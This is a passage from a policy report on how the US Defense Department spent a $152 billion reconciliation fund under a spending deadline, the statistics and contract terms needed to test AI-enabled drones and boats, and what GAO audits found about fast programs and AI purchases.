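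President Trump ordered the fiscal 2027 cut on April 3, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The FY2027 Mandatory Spending Sequester*, 2026). The money lasts until September 2029, but under current law the cut returns each October, so an office loses more the longer it waits. An office that held $100 million until the last year of the fund would have $91.7 million after the first cut, $84.1 million after the second and $77.1 million after the third.

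OMB expected almost none of the reconciliation money to be unobligated by October. It estimated that the cut would reach only $317 million of unobligated defense balances, most of it in a fund for the national defense stockpile. That was optimistic, since $126 billion was not yet on contract at the end of April. If that money had still been unobligated on October 1, the cut would have taken about $10.5 billion. The White House's *Budget Process* (2026) also asked Congress to end the cut for mandatory defense money, including unobligated balances. If Congress had agreed before October, the department could have waited to commit the money without losing any of it to the cut.

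### The closeout figures

The department announced on October 28 that it had obligated $148.5 billion of $152.4 billion, which it gave as 97.5 percent (release reposted in Newsroom America's *Department of War Obligates 97.5% of $152.4 Billion OBBBA Funding*, 2026). The Navy and Air Force departments each obligated 99.2 percent of their shares, and the Army 98.1 percent. The rest of the department obligated 94.9 percent and accounted for $2.9 billion of the $3.9 billion left unobligated. If the cut applies to all $3.9 billion, it will take about $324 million.

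A lower total appeared on October 2, when Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized a Breaking Defense report that the department had obligated $142 billion before the deadline. That is close to the Senate aide's estimate of about $140 billion, and the aide had warned that the final share might be higher. Both figures date from the last days of the fiscal year or just after, when officials were still signing contracts and entering them in the accounts. This probably explains most of the $6.5 billion difference, although the October 28 release does not give a reason. The new figure is also provisional, since the department calls it an "early closeout estimate" and expects final data by the end of 2026.

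### Money for drones and AI

No published figure shows how much of the $148.5 billion went to AI-enabled systems. The best evidence is the February plan, which shows what the department intended to buy. The amounts below come from Breaking Defense's account of the plan and Federal News Network's *DoD plans to spend entire $152 billion from reconciliation bill*.

| Purpose | Planned amount | Office, where named |
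|---|---|---|
| Medium uncrewed boats | $2.1 billion | Navy |
| Commercial technology for military use | $2 billion | Defense Innovation Unit |
| Small uncrewed boats | $1.5 billion | Navy |
| Small-drone industry | $1.4 billion | Details classified |
| Uncrewed undersea vehicles | $1.3 billion | Navy |
| One-way attack drones | $1 billion | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
| AI and automation at shipyards and suppliers | $450 million | Navy |
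| The department's own AI platform and pilot projects | $250 million | Department-wide |
| AI for cyber operations | $250 million | Cyber Command |

The Defense Innovation Unit buys technology from commercial companies, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group coordinates the development and fielding of drones. Excluding the innovation unit's $2 billion, which could pay for many kinds of technology, the amounts in the table total about $8.3 billion, a little over 5 percent of the fund. The true figure for AI could be higher, because the department classified its plans for some large programs, including the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone that flies alongside fighters. It could also be lower, because some of the boats and drones may have no machine-learning model, and money for an industry can pay for factories as well as aircraft.

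The department sped up some kinds of purchase far more than others. CBO's figures show that the original request for fiscal 2026 included $4.9 billion of the $16 billion in the section on low-cost weapons, which covers small drones, the innovation unit and much of the AI money. By February, the department planned to use about $15.4 billion of it that year, three times as much. Munitions rose about as steeply. Shipbuilding hardly changed, because the original request had already included all of it. CBO describes the $113 billion in the request as a placeholder, and the department prepared it before the law passed, so it may never have been a carefully planned schedule. Still, much of the increase was in the part of the fund most likely to pay for new kinds of weapons.

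After talking with Congress, the department did hold back part of the funding for the Defense Innovation Unit, the Economic Defense Unit, and the Office of Strategic Capital, which finances companies important to defense. It wanted to "preserve investment options into Fiscal Year 2027", according to the October release, which gives no amounts. If all three offices belong to the group that had $2.9 billion left, the reserve is at most that much, and the cut to it no more than about $240 million. The department was evidently willing to accept an 8.3 percent cut in exchange for more time to choose its investments, though it did not mention testing as a reason.

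### September 2025

The Pentagon had set a spending record the year before, without a reconciliation deadline. It awarded $93.4 billion in contracts and grants in September 2025, including $50.1 billion in the last five working days, according to *Pentagon Should Focus on Defense Priorities, not Lavish Dinners*, a report by Open the Books, a group that tracks government spending. Since 2008, the average had been $62.4 billion in September and $28.9 billion in other months.

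Open the Books drew attention to purchases that look frivolous, such as $6.9 million of lobster tail and $225.6 million of furniture. Furniture was only about a quarter of 1 percent of the month's total, and lobster was far less. The $5.9 billion for computing and telecommunications matters more here because it is closer to AI, though readers can't tell from the total alone whether those purchases were poor.

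The two surges also had different causes. In September 2025, offices mostly faced the ordinary expiry of annual money. Open the Books wants Congress to let the Pentagon carry part of its budget into the next year. The reconciliation funds could already be carried over, at a cost of 8.3 percent, but the department still used almost all of them before October. This suggests that carryover may do little to slow spending if it comes with a penalty and leaders want the money used quickly. But this is only one case, and offices that expected to lose all their money might have rushed even more.

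The 2026 surge came on top of the usual one. Bloomberg Government projected that federal contract spending in fiscal 2026 would pass $1 trillion for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026).

### When waiting for a test pays

An office with $100 million of reconciliation money in August 2026 could sign a contract for a new system that month, or test the system first and sign in December. Waiting would cost the office $8.3 million, but a serious flaw in the system could easily cost more.

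Suppose the money is for small uncrewed boats that use a model to steer around other vessels. Let p be the chance that the design has a serious flaw, and s the share of the contract's value that the Navy would lose by finding the flaw only after signing. If the Navy signs in August, it expects $100 million × (1 − ps) of value. If it waits, and the test reliably finds any flaw in time to avoid the loss, it gets $91.7 million of value. Waiting is better when ps exceeds 8.3 percent.

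The test also costs money and delays the boats' delivery to the fleet. If the test costs $3 million and the delay costs the Navy the equivalent of $4 million, the threshold rises to 15.3 percent.

| Chance of a serious flaw | Loss that justifies waiting, counting only the cut | Loss that justifies waiting, with test and delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 83 percent of the contract's value | Waiting never pays |
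| 20 percent | 42 percent | 77 percent |
| 30 percent | 28 percent | 51 percent |
| 50 percent | 17 percent | 31 percent |

The Navy should sign before the cut if it is buying another ship of a type it has sailed for decades, because the chance of a serious new flaw is small. Waiting could easily be worth it for a new AI model that has never steered a boat in a crowded harbor, though less so if the test is unreliable. If the test finds only half of all serious flaws, ps has to exceed about 15 percent to justify waiting, even before counting the costs of testing and delay.

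The harm from delay is the hardest item to estimate. Four months may matter little for boats that the Navy won't send to sea until 2028, but during a war they could matter more than everything else in the calculation.

The share s depends on the contract. If the Navy can change the design cheaply after signing, it can sign in August, test in the fall and lose very little. If it has agreed to a fixed design and ordered the whole fleet, s may be large. The Navy could also obligate $30 million for prototypes in August and hold back $70 million for production, which would cost it $5.8 million.

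Some contracts leave most of the money uncommitted. In late September 2026, a Pentagon task force and the Army announced ten counter-drone awards worth billions of dollars but had obligated only $50 million, less than 1 percent of the total (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards*). The rest depended on money from Congress in the new fiscal year, not on test results, but an agreement like this also leaves time to test before the larger orders.

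The calculation is different for the public, as it was with the Air Force base's furniture. The $8.3 million goes toward reducing the deficit, and if it does about as much good there, the public's only reasons not to wait are the costs of testing and delay. The program office therefore has a reason to sign sooner than the public would want.

If the money expired completely on October 1, the office should almost always sign, because even a badly flawed boat is usually worth more to it than nothing.

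### The case for speed and the case against it

Officials argued that they could commit the money both quickly and carefully. A senior official told Breaking Defense in June that the department was trying to get the most out of every dollar "in a timely, yet responsible, manner". Hurst, in the October release, credited "aggressive, disciplined execution" and said that the money would strengthen the military's immediate readiness for combat. The military did at least need munitions. At the end of April, Hurst had said that the war in Iran had cost about $25 billion so far, most of it for munitions.

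Elaine McCusker, a former acting comptroller now at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argued in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon races to spend $152B reconciliation pot* that the risk of moving fast should be minimal if the money went to programs with mature requirements and to long-standing funding gaps. She also warned that even an 8.3 percent loss could have consequences.

Much of the fund fits her description. The plan included $5.4 billion for two destroyers, $2.7 billion for three refueling ships and $490 million for 245 more cruise missiles of an existing type. CBO found that the department had requested less in its regular budget for buying and developing weapons than it had planned, which suggests that the fund paid for some things the department would have bought anyway. Officials can buy more of a familiar missile quickly without skipping much preparation.

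McCusker's condition is harder to meet for the drones, uncrewed boats and AI pilot projects. A program can have mature requirements and still depend on a model that nobody has tried in service. She also acknowledged that late funding, staff cuts and the late regular budget had "definitely challenged the system". Another official told Breaking Defense that program offices were struggling to meet the deadline while ensuring fair prices and enough oversight. This is similar to the concern that overworked staff write worse contracts, but one anonymous official's account cannot show how often that happened.

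Critics in Congress mostly objected to the lack of control. Senator Angus King, an independent who votes with the Democrats, called the fund "essentially a slush fund". Ten Democratic senators, including Jeff Merkley, questioned why the department had classified its first plan when the plan included items such as barracks repairs.

Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, developed the criticism in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon plans for reconciliation slush fund make a perfect case*. He complained that the full plan arrived six months late, gave little detail on individual programs, and added $38 billion to what the Pentagon had said it would use in fiscal 2026. He suspected that the Pentagon added the money partly for appearances, since it is harder to ask for a $1.5 trillion budget while holding unspent money. The department did ask for that budget, including $350 billion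 from a second reconciliation law. If Murphy is right, removing the 8.3 percent cut would not have ended the rush. But he offers no direct evidence of the department's motives, and his objections concern congressional oversight more than testing.

### What later evidence could show

Obligation figures measure how fast the department committed the money, not how well it wrote the contracts or whether the systems work. A careful Navy contract with room for testing would count the same as an old one copied the night before the deadline. The 97.5 percent also includes spending that bought no equipment, such as about $2.6 billion for one-time bonuses of $1,776 to service members.

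The contracts would be the earliest evidence of quality. Auditors could check whether those signed in August and September gave testers enough drones, access to the model and time to retest after repairs. They could then compare them with contracts for similar systems signed in the spring, and look for common signs of haste, such as single bids and later changes. The 2025 law gave the department's inspector general less than $50 million to oversee how the department uses the fund.

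Evidence about how well the systems work will take longer, because prototypes ordered in September 2026 may not reach operational testers until 2027 or 2028. If those tests find faults, some programs may have trouble paying for repairs. The stopgap for fiscal 2027 covers only programs that received regular appropriations in fiscal 2026, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. A program that was funded entirely through reconciliation and has obligated all of those funds has no new money while the stopgap lasts.

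Researchers will also need to know which contracts the fund paid for. The February plan did not cover individual programs, but the budget documents the department released in April list line by line how it was allocating its 2026 money. Researchers should be able to use them to trace many of the boats and drones, though not the classified ones.

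## What testing an AI-enabled system takes and where a deadline can cut it short

Testers need more from a contract for a machine-learning model than from one for a truck or a radio, because they have to examine the model's training data as well as the machine that carries the model. They may also have to repeat much of the work whenever the developer changes the model.

### Why a learned model is harder to test

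Engineers testing an aircraft can measure it at a few speeds and altitudes and estimate the rest, because its behavior usually changes smoothly in between. They also know from physics where to expect sudden changes, such as near the speed of sound. No comparable theory exists for learned models. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a model may fail at scattered points within its normal conditions of use, not only at the extremes. Testers who estimate a model's behavior between test points tend to overestimate how predictable it is.

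A model's behavior also depends on its training examples. Suppose the maker of the reconnaissance drone in the earlier example trained its model mostly on pictures of tanks in summer. The model might learn to pick out dark shapes on green ground rather than tanks, and nobody would notice until the drone was used in snow. Engineers could not find the problem by reading the model as they would read ordinary code, because a vision model can consist of hundreds of millions of numbers that mean little individually.

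The usual measures of progress can mislead a buyer of AI systems. The Pentagon rates new technology on a nine-level readiness scale designed mainly for hardware. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a model could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A program office might call such a model ready because it runs properly on an aircraft.

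An enemy will look for such weaknesses. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires live-fire testing to include attempts to fool a model with misleading inputs, tamper with its training data, and extract information from it. An enemy whose decoys fail can build better ones within months, so a good test result can go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

Operators can also trust a model too much or too little. An operator who has seen fifty correct alerts in a row may barely look at the next one, while one who saw two false alarms on the first day may ignore an alert about a real tank. Testers have to check whether operators rely on the model when it is right and question it when it is wrong.

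### From the conditions of use to the field trial

Testing starts with a description of where the system will operate, who will use it, what an enemy may do and which mistakes matter most. A poorly chosen measure at this stage can make all the later test results misleading. Suppose the Army requires the drone's model to classify 95 percent of objects correctly. On one flight, the drone passes 20 military vehicles and 2,000 other objects, such as tractors and sheds. The model finds 19 of the vehicles but also raises an alert for 100 of the other objects. It has classified 95 percent of the objects correctly, as required, but only 19 of its 119 alerts, or 16 percent, are for military vehicles.

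The Department of Defense guidebook gives a similar example, a chemical detector. If the contractor earns its bonus for catching every attack, it will train the model to sound the alarm too readily, perhaps so often that troops cannot use the detector. Only people who know the mission can decide how many false alarms to accept for one more detection.

The guidebook also cites two failures of Cruise's self-driving cars, one of which injured a pedestrian. According to the analysis, the failures resulted from a combination of causes, including outdated road maps and tests that did not cover all the safety-critical conditions the cars would meet. Cruise essentially shut down after the injury.

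The next step is to set aside data for testing. Developers train the model on one set of examples, tune it on a second, and share a third set with testers to measure the result. The Department of Defense manual adds an independent test set that developers never see. It must share no examples with the other sets, and it should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. Without this set, a company could tune the model to the test, even unintentionally.

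Even if the test set is secret, testers need to know what was in the training data to be sure they are testing the model on something new. Two video frames filmed a second apart are different pictures, but a model trained on one will probably recognize the other.

Testers can then test the model alone, which is quick because a computer can run through thousands of pictures without anyone flying a drone. They measure average performance, then look for the worst errors, for instance by changing a picture slightly and checking whether the answer changes. The results apply only to the trained version they tested, because retraining may produce a model that behaves differently, even with the same data.

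After that, the model goes into the drone. The developer may have to compress it to fit the onboard computer. Compression can change the model's outputs, and a dirty lens can make them worse. Engineers usually put the parts together in stages, starting in simulation and ending with hardware close to the production version. Each stage takes longer to prepare than the one before. If engineers trace a fault to the model, the developer may have to go back to the data and start again.

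Some designs include a simpler backup that takes over when the learned model seems unreliable. This can make the drone safer, but testers must also check that the drone switches at the right moment, that the backup can do the job, and that the two do not interfere with each other.

Field trials come next, and the operators are the kind of soldiers who will use the drone, not engineers or a hand-picked crew. The soldiers should be busy and tired in some trials and bored in others, because they supervise machines differently in each state. Testers watch whether the soldiers notice the model's mistakes in time to act.

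Testing continues after delivery. The manual requires programs to monitor the system and to decide in advance what changes will trigger new tests. Most programs can close down much of their test operation once a system is in service, but the guidebook warns that an AI program will have to keep paying for its test staff and equipment.

A spending deadline mostly threatens the early steps that depend on the contract, while a fielding deadline threatens the field trials and retests at the end.

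### How many trials are enough

A simple formula gives the number of trials needed to show that a system is reliable, provided that it never fails during the test. Let R be the required reliability, meaning the share of trials in which the drone does its job. If the drone's true reliability is only R, it will get through n independent trials without a failure with probability Rⁿ. Testers want such a lucky run to be unlikely. If C is the confidence they want, they need Rⁿ to be no more than 1 − C, which gives

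n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

To show 95 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence, the Army needs 32 trials (n = ln(0.20) / ln(0.95) = 31.4, rounded up). To show 99 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence, it needs 299 (n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up).

| Required reliability | Trials for 80 percent confidence | Trials for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 16 | 29 |
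| 95 percent | 32 | 59 |
| 99 percent | 161 | 299 |

These are minimums, because even a good drone sometimes fails. A drone with a true reliability of 98 percent, better than the required 95 percent, has only a 52 percent chance of completing 32 trials without a failure. If the Army wants to allow one failure and keep the same confidence, it must plan for 59 trials. A schedule with time for only 32 trials could easily end without establishing whether the drone meets the requirement.

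The formula also assumes that the trials represent the missions the drone will fly. Suppose 5 percent of missions take place in fog, and the drone always fails in fog but never otherwise. Its overall reliability is 95 percent, so it has about a one-in-five chance of passing all 32 trials. Even if it passed, it would be useless to troops stationed on a foggy coast.

To avoid this, testers can set a separate requirement for each important condition. Showing 95 percent reliability at 80 percent confidence in each of four conditions takes 128 trials. If the Army instead divided its original 32 trials equally among them, eight successful flights in fog would show only about 82 percent reliability there. Combinations of conditions matter too, because a model that works in fog and at dusk separately may fail when they occur together. Three kinds of weather, two light levels, and vehicles with and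 without netting make twelve combinations, which would take 384 trials.

Each update raises the same problem, because the formula strictly applies only to the version that flew. A drone that gets a new model every month would need 32 new trials every month. Testers can often do less by running the old test pictures through the new model overnight, comparing its answers with the previous model's, and flying only where something changed or where a mistake would be most serious. But they need access to the new model, and it could still have new faults that none of the old pictures reveal.

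### Saving time with simulation and sequential tests

Testers can save flights by deciding after each trial whether to continue. If the Army has planned 32 trials with no failures allowed, it can stop at the first failure. A drone with 80 percent reliability has its first failure on the fifth trial, on average. A good drone still has to complete all 32 flights, so stopping early saves the least time on the systems that are ready to use.

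Repeating the test until the drone passes would defeat its purpose. A drone with 90 percent reliability has only a 3 percent chance of completing 32 trials without a failure. If the company retests the drone after minor changes that do not improve its reliability, up to ten tests in all, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 29 percent. An office with a delivery date to meet may be tempted to count only the successful test.

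Testers can also use each result to choose the next test. If the model has low confidence in identifying a truck in light haze, they can thicken the haze or turn the truck until the model gets it wrong. This search finds serious faults much faster than random trials. It cannot show how often the drone will fail in service, because the testers chose conditions they expected to cause trouble. The Army would therefore need both this search and random trials. The automated tools for the search depend on a simulator that the department has approved for the purpose.

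A simulator can complete 299 flights in a night, including ones that would be too dangerous on a range. The formula then gives the drone's reliability in the simulator, which may differ from its reliability outdoors because a model can rely on details that no engineer thought to simulate, such as the way a real camera blurs the edge of a shadow. Simulators that the Department of Defense has already approved for ordinary weapons will therefore probably need new checks before testers use them for AI. In early 2025, the department's guidebook described simulation as not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions, though it could help with earlier work.

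Good simulators of enemy equipment are also scarce. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports that recent shipboard electronic warfare programs had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. DOT&E wants the department to invest in a credible simulated test range for autonomous systems. A program on a tight deadline may not find a suitable simulator, and building one takes time and money that the contract may not allow for.

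### What the official guidance covers

Official advice on testing AI is plentiful. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) found 240 distinct practices in 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. It counted a practice only if the document explained what to examine, when, and by what standard. The count does not measure how often programs follow these practices.

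*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) used scenarios to check whether the rules for the Pentagon's software route could handle typical problems with AI. It rated the coverage of testing as "explicit", meaning the rules address the problem directly. But that rating depends partly on guidance from the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, because the route's general rules do not include the AI-specific measures. GAO notes that programs must follow test policy but can generally treat guidance as optional. A program office short of time could therefore skip the advice that deals with AI most directly without breaking a rule.

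The 2024 manual on operational testing is policy, so it is harder to ignore. It concentrates on models trained on labeled examples, such as the drone's. It excludes generative AI (the technology behind chatbots) and models that learn by trial and error, because the department considered test methods for them immature. The latest entry on testing AI in DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, is the February 2025 guidebook. The department has since added a guidebook on autonomous systems and a manual on cyber testing, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026). According to GAO, the department planned in March 2026 to revise its wider policies on testing weapons by the end of the year.

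The department has set its fastest schedule for the kind of AI that the manual leaves out. In a strategy memo dated January 9, the Department of War (2026) ordered its AI office to arrange for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. This fielding deadline recurs with every new release. It seems to apply to large general-purpose models rather than to a small vision model in a drone, but the memo also calls for AI agents that help plan campaigns and support decisions about strikes. Thirty days may be enough to rerun a set of stored questions, but it leaves little time to find out how tired officers use the new model in a realistic exercise.

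The memo also directs officials to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification. This could mean removing causes of testing delays, such as a shortage of range time, or treating the tests themselves as blockers. The same passage creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law, which presumably include much of the operational testing manual.

The memo called for first demonstrations of seven projects within six months, and it named the July 2025 budget law as one source of money for faster work on AI. An office using money from that law on one of these projects could have had to show results in July to meet the fielding deadline and sign its remaining contracts by the end of September to meet the spending deadline.

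### How a rushed contract can weaken a later test

The department's guidance explains how some gaps in a contract affect tests. Much less evidence shows that haste causes those gaps.

| Missing from the contract | Does the gap weaken the test? | Does haste cause the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data and the model | Documented in official guidance | Inferred |
| Enough test units | Inferred from the number of trials needed | Inferred |
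| Clear requirements | Documented in official guidance | Partly documented, for year-end contracts in general |
| Money for retesting | Official guidance documents the need to retest; the effect of a shortage is inferred | Inferred |

Access to data and the model is the most clearly documented problem. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the contract determines which data the government may see, which has "enormous effects" on testing. The standard contract definition of data may not include the examples used to train the model, and the definition of software may not include the model itself. Ordinary procurement rules also start from the presumption that the government will not pay for data. An office that copies the usual clauses in a hurry may therefore give up access without noticing.

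The testers would then have to judge the model by watching the whole drone. If the drone missed a tank, they could not easily tell whether the model, the camera or the radio link was the cause, and they could not check whether their test pictures resembled the training data. They would need more flights and would still learn less about the model. The guidebook predicts longer testing when companies refuse to share data, but it does not measure how much longer.

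The operational testing manual should prevent some of this. It makes the program manager responsible for getting testers the training data and the model's technical details, and it directs test organizations to help with the contract. But that help is useful only if someone asks for it before the contract is signed, and a contracting officer with three weeks left before the deadline may not wait for the testers' comments.

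A shortage of test units slows testing. If each drone can make four test flights a day, ten drones can complete 299 trials in eight days, while two drones need 38. The testers may respond by flying fewer trials or may leave out tests in fog. Two drones may also be too few to reveal that cameras vary from one unit to the next. Small orders are not always the result of haste, since an office with a whole year to prepare may still decide that it can afford only two drones.

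Vague requirements are common whether or not a deadline is near. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) lists requirements that are incomplete, subjective or impossible to test among the main difficulties with autonomous systems. For example, a contract might require a drone to find targets "as well as a human" without specifying whether that means an average soldier or the best one. If the drone does better than the average soldier but worse than the best, the Army and the company can argue about whether it passed.

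This is the only gap with some direct evidence linking it to year-end buying. The Senate's 1980 review found poorly defined statements of work in hurried contracts. The review covered government purchases in general, long before the military bought machine-learning models, so it makes the link plausible but does not show how common it is today.

A more detailed contract is not always better. The AI guidebook warns that fixing the pass mark too early can get in the way of developing a model, and it recommends flexible agreements while companies are still trying out different approaches. A short, loosely worded contract for a few prototypes, signed in late September, might suit the testers well. The same wording is riskier if the Army uses it to order a thousand drones.

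Money for retesting is easy to leave out of a contract because ordinary schedules assume each task happens once. Developers of learned models usually train several versions before one is good enough, and each version needs testing. If the Army's contract pays for one round of tests and the drone fails in fog, the company can retrain the model, but the Army has to find more money to check the result. Or it might accept the retrained model after a few demonstration flights. A contract signed in September can avoid this by including a second round of tests.

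Even with the right contract terms, the department needs people who can use them. DOT&E lists expertise in software integration and data analysis among the department's needs for testing AI-enabled systems, and it plans to study how recent staff cuts have affected the test workforce. Any shortage of these staff would affect the testing of drones ordered at any time of year, not only those ordered near the September deadline.

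## What GAO audits found about fast programs and AI purchases

Under official guidance, program offices should bring in testers before they sign a contract, and GAO has checked whether they do. Between December 2025 and July 2026, it published four reports, on test policy, AI purchases, waste in weapons buying and the department's most expensive programs. The reports describe how programs prepared for testing and, in a few cases, what officials gave up to move faster. None was designed to study spending deadlines.

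### Test policy and eight weapon programs

In the December 2025 audit, GAO judged the department against four practices it had observed at successful companies. These companies involve testers when they first plan a product, test repeatedly while the design can still change, and ask users for feedback until the product is finished. Their testers also use a digital twin, a virtual copy of the product that updates as new data arrive, and a digital thread, a shared record of design and test data.

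The auditors compared these practices with the test policies of the department and of the Army, Navy and Air Force. They then read the acquisition strategies and test plans of eight programs. The Air Force programs were the T-7A training jet and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. The Army programs were the XM30 combat vehicle, a new assault aircraft and an augmented-reality headset. The Navy programs were the Ford-class aircraft carrier and a landing craft.

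GAO found no evidence that any of the eight programs had used the practices in its testing. Eight programs cannot represent the whole department, but GAO had looked for programs that might already be using modern design tools or test methods, so the sample should have made the department look better than it is.

Officials in nearly half of the programs said they had not asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy. Air Force testers, who depend on acquisition officials to secure data and models through the contract, said one consequence was that getting these from the company had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiations. The department's guidebook on AI predicts longer testing when companies withhold data. The extra year gives a rough idea of how much longer, but it comes from testers' recollections about aircraft, not from a count of AI programs.

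Navy testers said that many program managers put off testing while they work on technical problems, and that the acquisition system gives managers no incentive to call testers sooner. This explanation has little to do with the budget calendar.

The policies for the urgent and software routes contained more of the four practices than the policies for major programs and the middle tier. So two of the routes that the department designed for speed had better test rules in their written policies.

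GAO made 13 recommendations. Nine were for the Army, Navy and Air Force to write the practices into their own test policies, and three were for adding them to department-wide policy. The last was for the department's acquisition officials to require testers' input into acquisition strategies. The department accepted seven in full and five in part.

The Navy rejected one GAO recommendation, which called for agreements on how users would give feedback throughout testing. It replied that its policy already directs programs to work with fleet operators and testers to choose each test's tasks, measures and conditions. GAO answered that this was no substitute for a process to collect users' views during the tests.

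One of the partial acceptances could matter for the contracts signed in 2026. The department agreed that testers should help with acquisition strategies but said its test policies lack the authority to require this until its acquisition policies change. Officials were still drafting those changes during GAO's review.

### Thirteen AI purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) covers 13 AI purchases at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. Auditors read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge.

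Four of the purchases were military. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Maven searches images for potential targets, which people then assess. The Army's Cyclops helps the XM30 combat vehicle find targets, and its Project Linchpin provides shared AI infrastructure and testing services. The Air Force's NIPRGPT is a chatbot for use across the department.

GAO chose the military cases for variety from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, so they do not show how common any problem is. The report lists six problems that officials at all five agencies GAO consulted had faced (the fifth was the Commerce Department). All five agreed partly because the auditors kept the problems that most agencies had raised and then confirmed them with the rest.

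Maven is the clearest military example of speed leading to a weak contract. The department first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials later found they could not hold companies accountable for the weekly deliveries they needed. They are now adding measures of model performance before awarding follow-on contracts. They also held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers and contracting staff, but still wanted more training afterward.

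Despite moving quickly, Maven officials also gave fairly small contracts to several companies and tested their products before committing to larger purchases.

A civilian case is more directly relevant to the concern about deadlines. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage. Officials told GAO that they could not meet key deadlines using the normal process for a new contract, so they used an existing one. That contract limited the AI terms they could add, so they could not require the company to test the system after the award.

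Almost the same sequence of too little time, borrowed contract terms and a missing test could threaten a military drone. But GAO does not say whether the deadlines concerned spending or delivery. The case also rests on the officials' own account and involves a planning tool, which is very different from a weapon.

Other testing problems were unrelated to haste. Officials at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology said that universal AI tests do not yet exist because AI systems vary so much. Agencies also lacked data scientists and software engineers. At Veterans Affairs, officials with little technical help struggled to decide how to compare companies' bids.

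Price was also a problem. The Army rejected one proposal for AI in the XM30 that would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year in license fees, or more than $500 million a year in total. Staff at the General Services Administration said they need repeated tests to judge whether a new version of a model is worth its often much higher price.

None of the four agencies systematically recorded what its staff had learned, because no policy required it. FEMA staff, for example, noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing between types of homes. They told the company but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere.

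The Defense Department's 2022 strategy for responsible AI called for a toolkit with standard contract language on testing and data rights, but the toolkit was reportedly still in development in September 2025. Such language would be especially useful near a spending deadline, because a contracting officer with three weeks left will probably copy existing clauses, and copying good AI clauses takes no longer than copying clauses written for airframes.

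GAO recommended that each agency require its officials to collect these lessons, including useful contract clauses, and share them through a government-wide collection. All four agencies agreed.

### Middle-tier programs with unfinished technology

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the department's most expensive programs: 75 major programs, 23 that use the middle tier and six that have not yet started on a formal route. The auditors used budget and schedule documents, interviews and a questionnaire sent to 72 programs. Many of the testing figures are therefore self-reported by program offices.

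The 23 middle-tier programs will cost at least $49 billion. Many programs start with technology that needs more time to develop than the five years the middle tier allows. GAO counts a technology as mature at level 7 of the nine-level readiness scale, or level 6 for satellites. By that standard, 18 of the 40 programs that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies.

Another 11 programs have started since 2018 without identifying which new technologies they depended on. The Army's XM30 program did not identify its own until seven years after it joined the fast route, and the Army then rated several of those technologies as immature.

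The five-year limit works as a kind of fielding deadline, but programs have usually been delayed. The program to give the B-52 bomber new engines has moved from the middle tier to the major route and now expects to provide a first capability 14 years after it began. Major programs expect to take just over 12 years on average.

That average may be too optimistic. Of 32 major programs GAO examined more closely, two had officially delayed their first operational date by more than a year. Eight others had postponed an earlier step, such as operational testing or the decision to start full production, without changing that date. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) noted the same weakness.

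When a test is delayed but the delivery date stays the same, the program has less time to fix the problems testers find. GAO considers further late deliveries likely. It does not report how many programs will instead cut tests short to meet the delivery date, which would be more dangerous.

| Practice | Programs reporting that they had done it or planned to |
|---|---|
| Collect feedback from users | 45 of 48 |
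| Have a formal agreement with users about their role in development | 13 of 48 |
| Test a complete physical prototype in operational conditions | At least 30 of 41 |
| Test a complete digital prototype in a simulated operational environment | 4 of 48 |
| Complete the recommended cybersecurity assessments before leaving the middle tier | 4 of 19 |

Only the last row is limited to middle-tier programs. A year earlier, three of 12 had reported completing or planning the assessments on time. Several programs told GAO they would do other cybersecurity tests later than the guidance recommended. If a late test finds a weakness, the company may have to change a finished design.

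GAO's one recommendation was that programs on fast routes start only with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the department agreed. This would probably help testers, who cannot judge a system's reliability while its main parts are still changing. It would help less with AI models, because the technology readiness scale is a poor measure of their maturity.

### The Army's augmented-reality headset

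The Integrated Visual Augmentation System provides the most expensive lesson about testing on the middle tier. The headset was meant to show soldiers maps, sensor images and other information in front of their eyes. The Army developed several versions between 2018 and 2025. They began with Microsoft's commercial HoloLens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026).

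| Version | Operational testing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Soldiers gave negative feedback | Produced, then put in storage |
| 1.1 | None | Produced, then put in storage |
| 1.2 | Army canceled an assessment planned for April 2025 | 400 units to help design a successor |

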